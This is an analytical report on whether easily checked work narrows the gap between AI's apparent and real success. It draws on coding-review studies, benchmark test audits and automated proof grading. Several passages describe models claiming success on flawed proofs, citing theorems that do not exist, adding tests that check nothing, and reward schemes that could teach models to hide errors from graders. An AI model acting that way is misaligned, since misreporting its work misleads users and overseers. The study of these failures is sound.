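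Commercial value draws investment to a field, but so does the ease of checking its work, which also attracts people who design benchmarks. Investment and benchmarks are therefore partly mediators, factors through which easy checking has its effect. Suppose that making a field fully checkable would narrow its gap by 0.40, with 0.16 coming from better rewards and 0.24 from the investment that the field attracts once developers can train on it. A researcher who compares only fields with equal investment would miss the 0.24 and estimate the effect of easy checking as just 0.16.

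Whether that is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone deciding whether to pay for automatic tests in accounting, for example, would want the full 0.40, because the investment that followed would result from the tests. Someone who wants to know whether approval rewards taught the models to impress would want to exclude the effect of investment. Even then, the remaining 0.16 could include better skill as well as less performativity.

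Comparing fields with equal investment can also introduce a new error. Legal work is hard to check, so if law attracts as much money as an easily checked field, something else must attract investors. Legal work may pay very well, or AI may be good at it. If AI is good at it, law would have an unusually narrow gap for a field that is hard to check, and the comparison would make verifiability look less important than it is.

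Investment can also make work easier to check, for instance by funding a test suite or consultants who write rubrics for slide decks. A field that looks checkable today may have become so because a company invested in it. Ideally, researchers would measure how easy the work was to check before that investment.

### Three explanations and the same five gaps

An invented example shows why it is so hard to choose between explanations by comparing ordinary fields. Let $V$ be a field's verifiability and $D$ its supply of companion factors, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, $D$ combines all four factors and they all help. Apparent success is 0.9 in every field, so the gap is 0.9 minus real success. Now imagine three worlds:

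- **World 1, performativity.** Where checking is hard, training rewards looking right, and the models learn to do that instead of the work. Real success is $0.5 + 0.4V$.
- **World 2, neglect.** Verifiability makes no difference. The models do badly in some fields because those fields have less data, money and so on. Real success is $0.5 + 0.4D$.
- **World 3, better teaching.** The models always do their best, but verifiable rewards teach them more skill. Real success is again $0.5 + 0.4V$.

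In the first five fields below, $V$ and $D$ are equal. The sixth is easy to check but neglected.

| Field | $V$ | $D$ | Gap in World 1 | Gap in World 2 | Gap in World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

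Someone who studied only fields A to E would find that the gap widens steadily as checking gets harder, but could not tell which world they were in. More precise measurements would not help, because the predictions for these fields are identical. Measuring field F would help, because a gap of about 0.04 would rule out neglect as the explanation, while a gap of about 0.32 would mean that verifiability had not helped the field. Real fields also differ for reasons unrelated to $V$ or $D$. If those differences are typically around 0.1, a difference of 0.28 should be noticeable, but relying on one field would be unwise.

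Field F cannot fully settle how neglect affects success. Karpathy's "plus" might mean that a field needs both verifiability and attention, in which case real success could be $0.5 + 0.4VD$. The gap in field F would then be 0.33, almost the same as in World 2. A field that is hard to check but well supplied would distinguish the two possibilities. With $V = 0.2$ and $D = 0.9$, its gap would be 0.04 in World 2, but 0.33 if a field needs both.

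Worlds 1 and 3 are a worse problem because they have the same formula, so their gaps match in field F and every other field. But in World 1, a developer should worry that approval rewards are teaching models to mislead people, whereas in World 3, the models simply lack skill at some kinds of work and the developer needs to find a way to teach them.

The raw comparison therefore does not show whether verifiability matters at all or whether the companion factors explain the whole pattern. Unusual fields can help answer that question. The comparison also does not show whether verifiability affects how good a model's work is or how good the model makes it look. Answering that requires looking at how models behave, for example whether a model's work gets worse when developers train the model for approval, or whether a model can identify faults in its work that it had not mentioned.

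### Adjusting for the companion factors

Researchers often deal with confounders by measuring them and using a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Suppose that the gap $G$ in a field is

$$G = \alpha + \beta_V V + \beta_D D + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta_V$ and $\beta_D$ are the true effects of verifiability and the companion factors, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the gap. If a researcher leaves out $D$, the estimated effect of verifiability will, on average, be

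$$b_V = \beta_V + \beta_D\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope of $D$ on $V$, or how much $D$ tends to rise when $V$ rises by 1. Statisticians call the extra term $\beta_D\,\delta$ omitted-variable bias. If verifiability has no effect, the companion factors have an effect of −0.4 and the slope is 0.9, then

$$b_V = 0 + (-0.4 \times 0.9) = -0.36.$$

Moving from the bottom to the top of the verifiability scale would appear to narrow a field's gap by 0.36, even though verifiability has no effect.

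Mixed explanations are no easier to detect. If verifiability and the companion factors each have an effect of −0.2, the apparent effect of verifiability is −0.38. It is −0.40 if verifiability has an effect of −0.4 and the companion factors have none, and −0.36 if the reverse is true. No realistic study of a few fields could measure the gap precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The bias can also run in the other direction. Suppose benchmarks widen the gap by 0.1 because developers tune their models to them, and benchmarks have a slope of 0.9 on verifiability. Leaving benchmarks out then adds 0.09 to the estimate, which changes it from −0.36 to −0.27. If this effect were strong enough, AI could disappoint as much in coding as in other fields even though easy checking did help.

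Including the companion factors in the regression removes the bias if the researcher can measure them, which is hard because there is no agreed way to quantify a field's data or its users' expertise. If the measure of $D$ is poor, the estimated effect of verifiability will still include some of the companion factors' effect. The earlier difficulty with mediators also remains when the researcher wants the total effect of verifiability.

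Even perfect measures would leave the estimate very uncertain if $V$ and $D$ usually rise and fall together. This is known as collinearity. Compared with a study in which the two are unrelated, it multiplies the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $V$ and $D$. At a correlation of 0.95 the standard error is about 3.2 times larger. To make up for that by studying more fields, a researcher would need about ten times as many, or roughly 82 instead of eight.

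A study of eight fields would already be ambitious. The regression has to estimate three numbers ($\alpha$, $\beta_V$ and $\beta_D$), which leaves five degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating how much the fields vary for other reasons. Suppose the standard error would be 0.1 if $V$ and $D$ were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be 0.32. A 95% confidence interval with five degrees of freedom extends about 2.6 standard errors each way, so an estimate of −0.4 would have an interval from about −1.2 to +0.4. That range includes no effect, a substantial effect in the wrong direction, and effects too large to be possible on this scale. If the researcher entered data, benchmarks, investment and expert users separately, only two degrees of freedom would remain.

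Adding unusual fields separates $V$ and $D$ much more effectively than adding ordinary ones. In fields A to E of the invented example, $V$ and $D$ have a correlation of exactly 1, so a regression cannot separate them. Adding field F alone lowers the correlation to 0.63, which makes the standard error only about 1.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. But the result then depends almost entirely on field F. If its tasks were unusually easy, that would appear in the regression as an effect of verifiability.

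## Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

Some qualities of code are much easier to check than others. A test suite can show within seconds whether a function returns the right value, but someone has to read the function to judge whether another programmer could maintain it. Researchers can therefore compare easy and hard checking within a single field, which avoids the differences in data, money and users between coding and law or medicine.

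Suppose that $Q_{fk}$ is how well models do on quality $k$ of the work in field $f$, and that

$$Q_{fk} = a + b\,V_{fk} + c\,D_f + e\,E_{fk} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $V_{fk}$ is how easily people can check that quality, $D_f$ is the field's overall supply of companion factors, and $E_{fk}$ is the data and effort that developers have devoted to that quality in particular. Subtracting one quality from another in the same field gives

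$$Q_{f1} - Q_{f2} = b\,(V_{f1} - V_{f2}) + e\,(E_{f1} - E_{f2}) + \text{noise}.$$

The term for the field has dropped out. If neglect of whole fields were all that mattered, as in World 2 of the invented example, the only remaining difference would be noise. But the term in $E$ remains, because developers may have worked harder on getting models to pass tests than on getting them to write good documentation.

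### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of this kind, using 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two of the open-source projects in METR's developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue alone, with basic tools and without seeing the human developer's tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

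METR's own staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 issues. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but the reviewers thought none of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood. Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, all four would fall short one time in 16.

The breakdown by type of problem is more useful. These counts follow from METR's percentages:

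| Quality | Usual way to check it | Problems among the 4 that passed | Problems among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | Tests | 1 | 11 |
| Adequate tests of its own | Partly a program, partly reading | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation | Reading | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting, linting and types | A program | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality | Reading | 2 | 7 |

Eleven of the 15 attempts had problems with formatting and linting, although METR's instructions told the agent to run any linting steps. Only nine had problems with general code quality, which a reader has to judge, and 12 with core functionality. Linting, which means running a program that scans code for style errors, takes no more effort than running tests, so these results suggest that easy checking is not enough to make models good at something.

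So the order of the qualities does not match how easy they are to check. With 15 attempts and no common standard for what counts as a problem, this is weak evidence against the importance of checking. It does suggest that whether a check exists matters less than whether anyone has used it to train the model. Many linters exist, for example, but a model does not learn from a linter unless its results affect the reward.

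### A function that worked

One of the four changes that passed was a function for cutting out part of a text. Computers sometimes store a single visible character, such as a family emoji, as several codes. The function had to count visible characters and never split one. It should return "hel" when asked for positions 0 to 3 of "hello", and the whole emoji when asked for the second of three emojis. The human developer had written 26 test cases, including empty texts, negative positions and end positions beyond the end of the text.

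The agent's function finds every boundary between visible characters, stores their positions and then cuts the text. It passed all the tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But METR also found that the change had too few tests of its own, poor documentation, faulty formatting and needlessly long code.

The code that METR reproduces illustrates the last of these. The library already has a function that counts visible characters, but the agent wrote its own. It also added checks on the type of each input that METR thought redundant. Another check can never have any effect, because the function sets a count to the number of boundaries plus one and then checks whether the count is zero. The tests also miss a small difference in behaviour. Given a starting position of 1.5, the agent's version stops with an error, while the human version continues.

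None of this would give an ordinary user a wrong answer, but the maintainers, the people who look after the project, would have to keep a second piece of counting code consistent with the first. METR estimated that the change would take 15 minutes to fix.

The four changes that passed their tests needed an estimated 26 minutes more work on average, about a third of the time the issues had originally taken. None was ready to merge, so by that measure the tests overstated success completely, but the agent had still done perhaps two thirds of the work, measured in hours. METR calls the time estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

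### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) ran a larger study with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. Each issue comes with the tests that accompanied the original human fix, and a model succeeds if its change passes them without breaking anything that worked before. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

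The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had merged at the time. METR did not tell them who had written each change. It concedes that maintainers may have recognised a fix from their own project, or guessed from a change's style that an AI wrote it, and either would probably have made the AI look worse. Other choices favoured the AI. METR deleted stray debugging files from the AI's changes and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in all four of the earlier changes that passed.

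The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Some of their decisions must therefore reflect taste, changed standards or chance, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 issues out of 100 and maintainers would accept 24 of its changes. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 24 ÷ 0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below its pass rate. Across the five models, the average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

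With only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Working back from METR's averages gives an adjusted gap of around 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so it is impossible to say whether pytest is a demanding project or had a strict reviewer.

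Maintainers rejected some changes that passed the tests because of style, and others because they broke other code or did not properly solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core functionality of its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many issues that had previously failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

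GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, with 61 and 63 passing changes respectively for the maintainers to judge, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality. Code quality was equally hard to check for both models, so something else must explain the difference. Perhaps Anthropic had put more effort into code quality or had better data.

### Why fewer changes are accepted than pass

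METR wanted to measure how far a benchmark score overstates an agent's usefulness, and 24 points is a reasonable estimate for these models. It is a poor estimate of how much worse models do when work is hard to check, mostly because an acceptable change has to behave correctly and also meet every other requirement. If a model met each of five independent requirements 80% of the time, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. Its acceptance rate would then be far below its rate of passing tests, even though it was just as good at the requirements that are hard to check as at the one that is easy to check.

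The agents also had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a reviewer. Human contributors usually revise their work after comments, so the original fixes were more finished than the AI's. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable changes, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems.

AI companies' neglect of certain parts of coding could explain the difference, but neglect of coding as a whole can't. The web is full of code that runs, whereas a project's conventions are often found only in its files and its maintainers' habits. AI companies also had an obvious reason to work on passing tests, since they advertised their scores on SWE-bench Verified. That incentive is partly a mediator, because the scores couldn't exist without the tests.

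### Faulty tests

The tests are not fully reliable. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark).

Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. For one issue in a project called pylint, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. For another issue, in the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find overly strict tests and likely to miss overly lenient ones.

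OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to a review assisted by AI agents.

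Strict and lenient tests distort the comparison in different directions. Take 100 invented changes, of which 60 behave correctly, and suppose that maintainers would accept 40 of those 60 and none of the others:

| Tests | Changes that pass | Gap if maintainers review everything | Gap if they review only what passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Too strict: a fifth of correct changes fail | 48 | 8 | 16 |
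| Too lenient: a quarter of faulty changes pass | 70 | 30 | 30 |

METR's main analysis corresponds to the last column, because it counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly failed change on only one issue. This result may not conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests rejected working code, and a maintainer may well refuse working code. METR's 31 changes were also not a random sample.

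Lenient tests are the greater worry. In the last row, 10 of the 30 points come from wrong behaviour that better tests would have caught, not from qualities that are hard to check. Some of METR's rejections for core functionality are probably of this kind. The problem was severe on the original SWE-bench, where a manual audit cited in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cut GPT-4's solve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

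Memorisation may have made the gap look smaller. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A model that has memorised the fix a maintainer merged will tend to write code that passes the tests and that the maintainer would accept.

### Newer models and ordinary use

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025. The closest thing to a repeat with later models comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 projects write 150 tasks and the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Tests and a language model apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the finished change. A change that misses any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest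 50.

One task is to write a new function that prints warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the maintainers' preferred version, but the change is not accepted because if someone later redirected the warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. Tests of current behaviour could not detect this problem, since the current behaviour is correct.

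Models have improved since. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks in June 2026, and LLM Reference, a site that copies Cognition's leaderboard data, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 in October. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the later one uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, which gives zero to runs that look up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. These overall scores also don't show whether changes failed on behaviour or on quality, so they can't be used to update METR's 24 points.

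Security bugs allow a neater comparison between a weak automatic check and a stronger one. Researchers at Northwestern University tested agents on 112 real bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). The newest Claude model they tried stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. For a bug in PHP, one kind of patch repaired the logic, while another raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke legitimate uses. Both checks were automatic, quick and objective, and the 29-point gap came from how much of the job each one covered.

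In everyday use, developers merge most of what agents write. Raida and Hou, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied 25,264 pull requests from mid-2025 that involved agents, and about 81% were merged, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). But the developers chose which tasks to give the agent and often corrected its code before merging it. In most cases, the same person reviewed and corrected the code.

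Some of these merges can hardly have involved a review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined pull requests meant to make software faster and found that developers merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from humans. Among merged pull requests, the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents and more than two and a half hours for humans. A merge after two minutes is closer to apparent success than to real success. It is some reassurance that the study found no significant difference between agents and humans on three simple measures of maintainability.

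### Looking for effort spent on appearance

Limited skill can explain everything so far, so performativity belongs in the explanation only if it predicts something that limited skill does not. If training had taught models to impress a reader, we would expect them to take the most care over what a reviewer notices first, such as documentation, tidy formatting and a good number of tests, and to cut corners in the underlying logic.

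METR's 2025 results look like the opposite. In the function for cutting text, the logic was right, but the documentation, formatting and tests all fell short. An agent trying to impress a maintainer would at least have run the linter. This counts against the idea that these agents had learned to please human code reviewers, though only mildly, given that four changes passed. The study also couldn't easily have found evidence for that idea, because METR's prompt told the agent to include proof that its change worked. An agent that wrote a long, confident pull request might just have been following instructions.

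Tests that check nothing would be better evidence for performativity. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of speed. Some of the added tests also pass on the old, slow code, so they make the agent look diligent without showing that the fix did anything. But speed is hard to test because timings vary from run to run, and an agent that didn't know how might add an ordinary test in good faith. The study also detected no association between including a test and getting the fix merged, so if the tests were meant to persuade maintainers, they don't seem to have worked.

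Long-winded code could also be an attempt to disguise bad work. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, compared the working habits of several models and found that Claude Opus 5 wrote the longest changes, at 1.65 times the median for the task, and commented most heavily in application code. If models padded their work to cover for failure, they should pad more when they struggle. But each model worked in much the same way on easy and hard tasks, and none of these habits predicted whether it would succeed. That fits a fixed habit of style better than an attempt to disguise bad work, although training on human approval could have produced the habit.

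Performativity can also be aimed at the tests instead of the reader. A model heavily rewarded for passing tests might learn to do whatever makes them pass and ignore the rest, which would fit both the PHP patch and the neglected documentation. But a model that never understood the cause of the crash would write the same patch. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know whether the model could have told that its patch left the flaw in place, and a count of passed tests and accepted changes doesn't show that.

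## Mathematics before and after proofs could be graded automatically

Written proofs became much easier to grade automatically between early 2025 and late 2026, which allows a comparison over time within one field. At the start of that period, developers could check a final answer against an answer key, but they had few reliable ways to grade a proof automatically. By the end, a program or a model could grade many proofs. If easier checking narrows the demo-to-deployment gap, the gap for proofs should have narrowed too. It probably did, but so much else changed over the same period that easier checking may not be the reason.

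### Full proofs in early 2025

By early 2025 the leading models rivalled top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. Eventually 11 models tried each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The researchers told the models that human judges would grade the work and that every step had to be shown. Two judges with experience of top national competitions marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

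They also asked three models to grade the solutions, and gave these graders the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. The table gives average marks out of 42 for seven of the models, and for all 11 together:

| Who wrote the solutions | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
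| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, earned 30% of the marks, and seven of the 11 models earned less than 5%. The 30% may overstate DeepSeek-R1's ability, because that version came out after the problems were public and could have been trained on solutions to them.

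Flawed logic was the most common error. Models also dismissed crucial steps as "trivial", or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. Rewarding only the final answer encourages that last habit, since a correct guess from small cases scores as well as a proof. Many models also put a final answer in a box even when the problem only asked for a proof. This points more directly to training, because developers often tell models to box the answer so that a program can find it. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number was a solution, then boxed only the number 2.

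Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3's answer stated that it could not give a rigorous solution. If we count a model's claim as apparent success, the gap between apparent and actual success was about 70 percentage points for the best model and more than 90 for most of the others.

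The AI graders' marks suggest that the models lacked skill, although the "bluff" in the paper's title implies that they were pretending. Given a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own attempts 19.5 marks, while the human judges gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 overrated its own attempts almost as much. If these models could not recognise a bad proof when they had the marking scheme, they probably could not recognise one while writing it, and they would have claimed success even without trying to impress anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour looks more like bluffing. When it struggled, it often cited theorems that the judges could not find, including in all four of its attempts at the last problem. But a lack of knowledge could also explain this, as with the South African references.

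The marks also show why developers could not simply have used an off-the-shelf model to judge proofs. o3-mini gave its highest mark to QwQ, whose solutions the human judges considered nearly worthless, perhaps because QwQ's attempts were simpler and easier to follow. Training other models on o3-mini's marks would have rewarded them for writing like QwQ. o4-mini's marks were much closer to those of the human judges, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

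### A program that checks every step

One way round this problem is to have models write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Turning such a proof into a reward takes four steps:

1. A person or a model states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model being trained writes a proof in Lean.
3. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems that already have proofs.
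4. The attempt earns the reward if the whole proof passes, provided it adds no new axioms and does not use `sorry`, a keyword that lets the writer skip a step.

Like other verifiable rewards, this reward gives no credit for confidence or polish, and one small mistake can cause an otherwise valid proof to be rejected. In a July 2025 discussion in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025), one participant said that developers used to translate many problems into Lean and train specialised systems to search for proofs, much as earlier systems had learned the board game Go. More recently, the participant said, developers had begun teaching general language models to write Lean, which lets a model check each step as it goes.

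The weak point is the translation between Lean and ordinary mathematical writing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$. The theorem is that $p(x) \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, which is true because

$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1).$$

They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, a false proof that factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at $x = 0$, where $p(x)$ is 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors instead and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who relied on the Lean check to judge the written argument would have approved a false proof.

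Something similar happened with a far more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. A Lean version accompanied the written paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two did not match. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs $m+5$. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and the model reached it by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

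It is very hard to earn a reward from Lean with a false theorem, as long as the theorem means the same thing in Lean as in English. The reward gives much less assurance about the text that a mathematician will read.

### A model that marks written proofs

The other way to get a reward is to train a better grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. They then trained a grader to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematician's score. If the true score was $s$ and the grader predicted $s'$, its reward was

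$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

or zero if it ignored the required format.

This meant the grader could easily earn the full reward for a bad proof by predicting a low score and reporting a fault that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these figures came from the second grader.

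The model that writes the proofs had a related problem. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the separate grader could easily find the flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the grader's score for the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. If the second grader is fully satisfied with the model's reasons, the rewards are:

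| Grader's score for the proof | What the model says about it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is complete | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | It has minor errors | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | It is complete | 0.50 |
| 0 | It is fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| 0 | It is complete | 0 |

Bluffing earns less than honesty in this table, but only because the grader spots the flaw. Suppose a proof is fatally flawed and there is a probability $p$ that the grader misses this and gives it full marks. A model that claims success can then expect a reward of $p$. A model that admits the flaw can expect

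$$0.76p + 0.24(1-p).$$

The two expected rewards are equal at $p = 0.5$, so honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the grader catches the flaw more than half the time. But both increase with $p$, so whatever the model says about its proof, it gets more reward when its mistakes are harder to find. Training could therefore still teach it to write errors that the grader misses.

Later in the project, automatic graders also replaced the mathematicians who labelled new proofs. The system ran many checks on each proof and labelled it correct if none found a genuine fault. A proof with a flaw that every check missed would be used in the next round of training as an example of a correct proof. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

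One comparison, on 91 contest-style problems, used the trained grader to measure success, so it can't show whether the model had learned to fool that grader. Marks from human experts are better evidence. The experts credited DeepSeekMath-V2 with five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and with 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the top human scored 90. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and improved the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Its complete solutions passed all 64 automatic checks. The developer also reports, without giving a figure, that when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its work. That is very different from the models of early 2025.

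### From contests to 722 manuscripts

AI then moved on to research problems, and OpenAI attempted ten of them for the First Proof challenge in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. By August the company was supplying formal checks itself, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* offers a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. Lean does not check citations, however, and experts soon told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, even though OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

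On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The main results of 300 manuscripts (about 42%) had Lean proofs, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

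A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the faults, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

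The totals of three withdrawals and 14 revisions aren't broken down by whether a manuscript had a Lean proof, so they don't show whether the manuscripts without one were worse. These 17 make up 2.4% of the release. If all of them were among the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs, the rate there would be 4%. Either figure could rise a good deal as people read more of the papers. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without Lean versions.

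Even a clean split between the manuscripts with Lean proofs and those without would be hard to interpret. A faithful Lean version would have exposed the sign error, but no Lean check would catch a missing citation. OpenAI may also have tried to write Lean proofs for more of the manuscripts and dropped or repaired those where the attempt revealed a mistake. Or it may have formalised the simplest ones first. Either way, the two groups would differ for reasons other than the check.

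Some of the papers looked worse than one would expect from a system that had learned to impress. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, quoted in Infobae, called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Roman Sauer, whose own method appears in two of the solutions, called them "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). If an unreadable paper contains a correct proof, its real success exceeds its apparent success and the gap is negative. We might expect this if developers had rewarded correct proofs and paid little attention to readers, though OpenAI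 has not said how it trained the model.

At least one recent claim is not open to this kind of scrutiny. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times, so the result is only an apparent success for now.

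### What a before-and-after comparison needs

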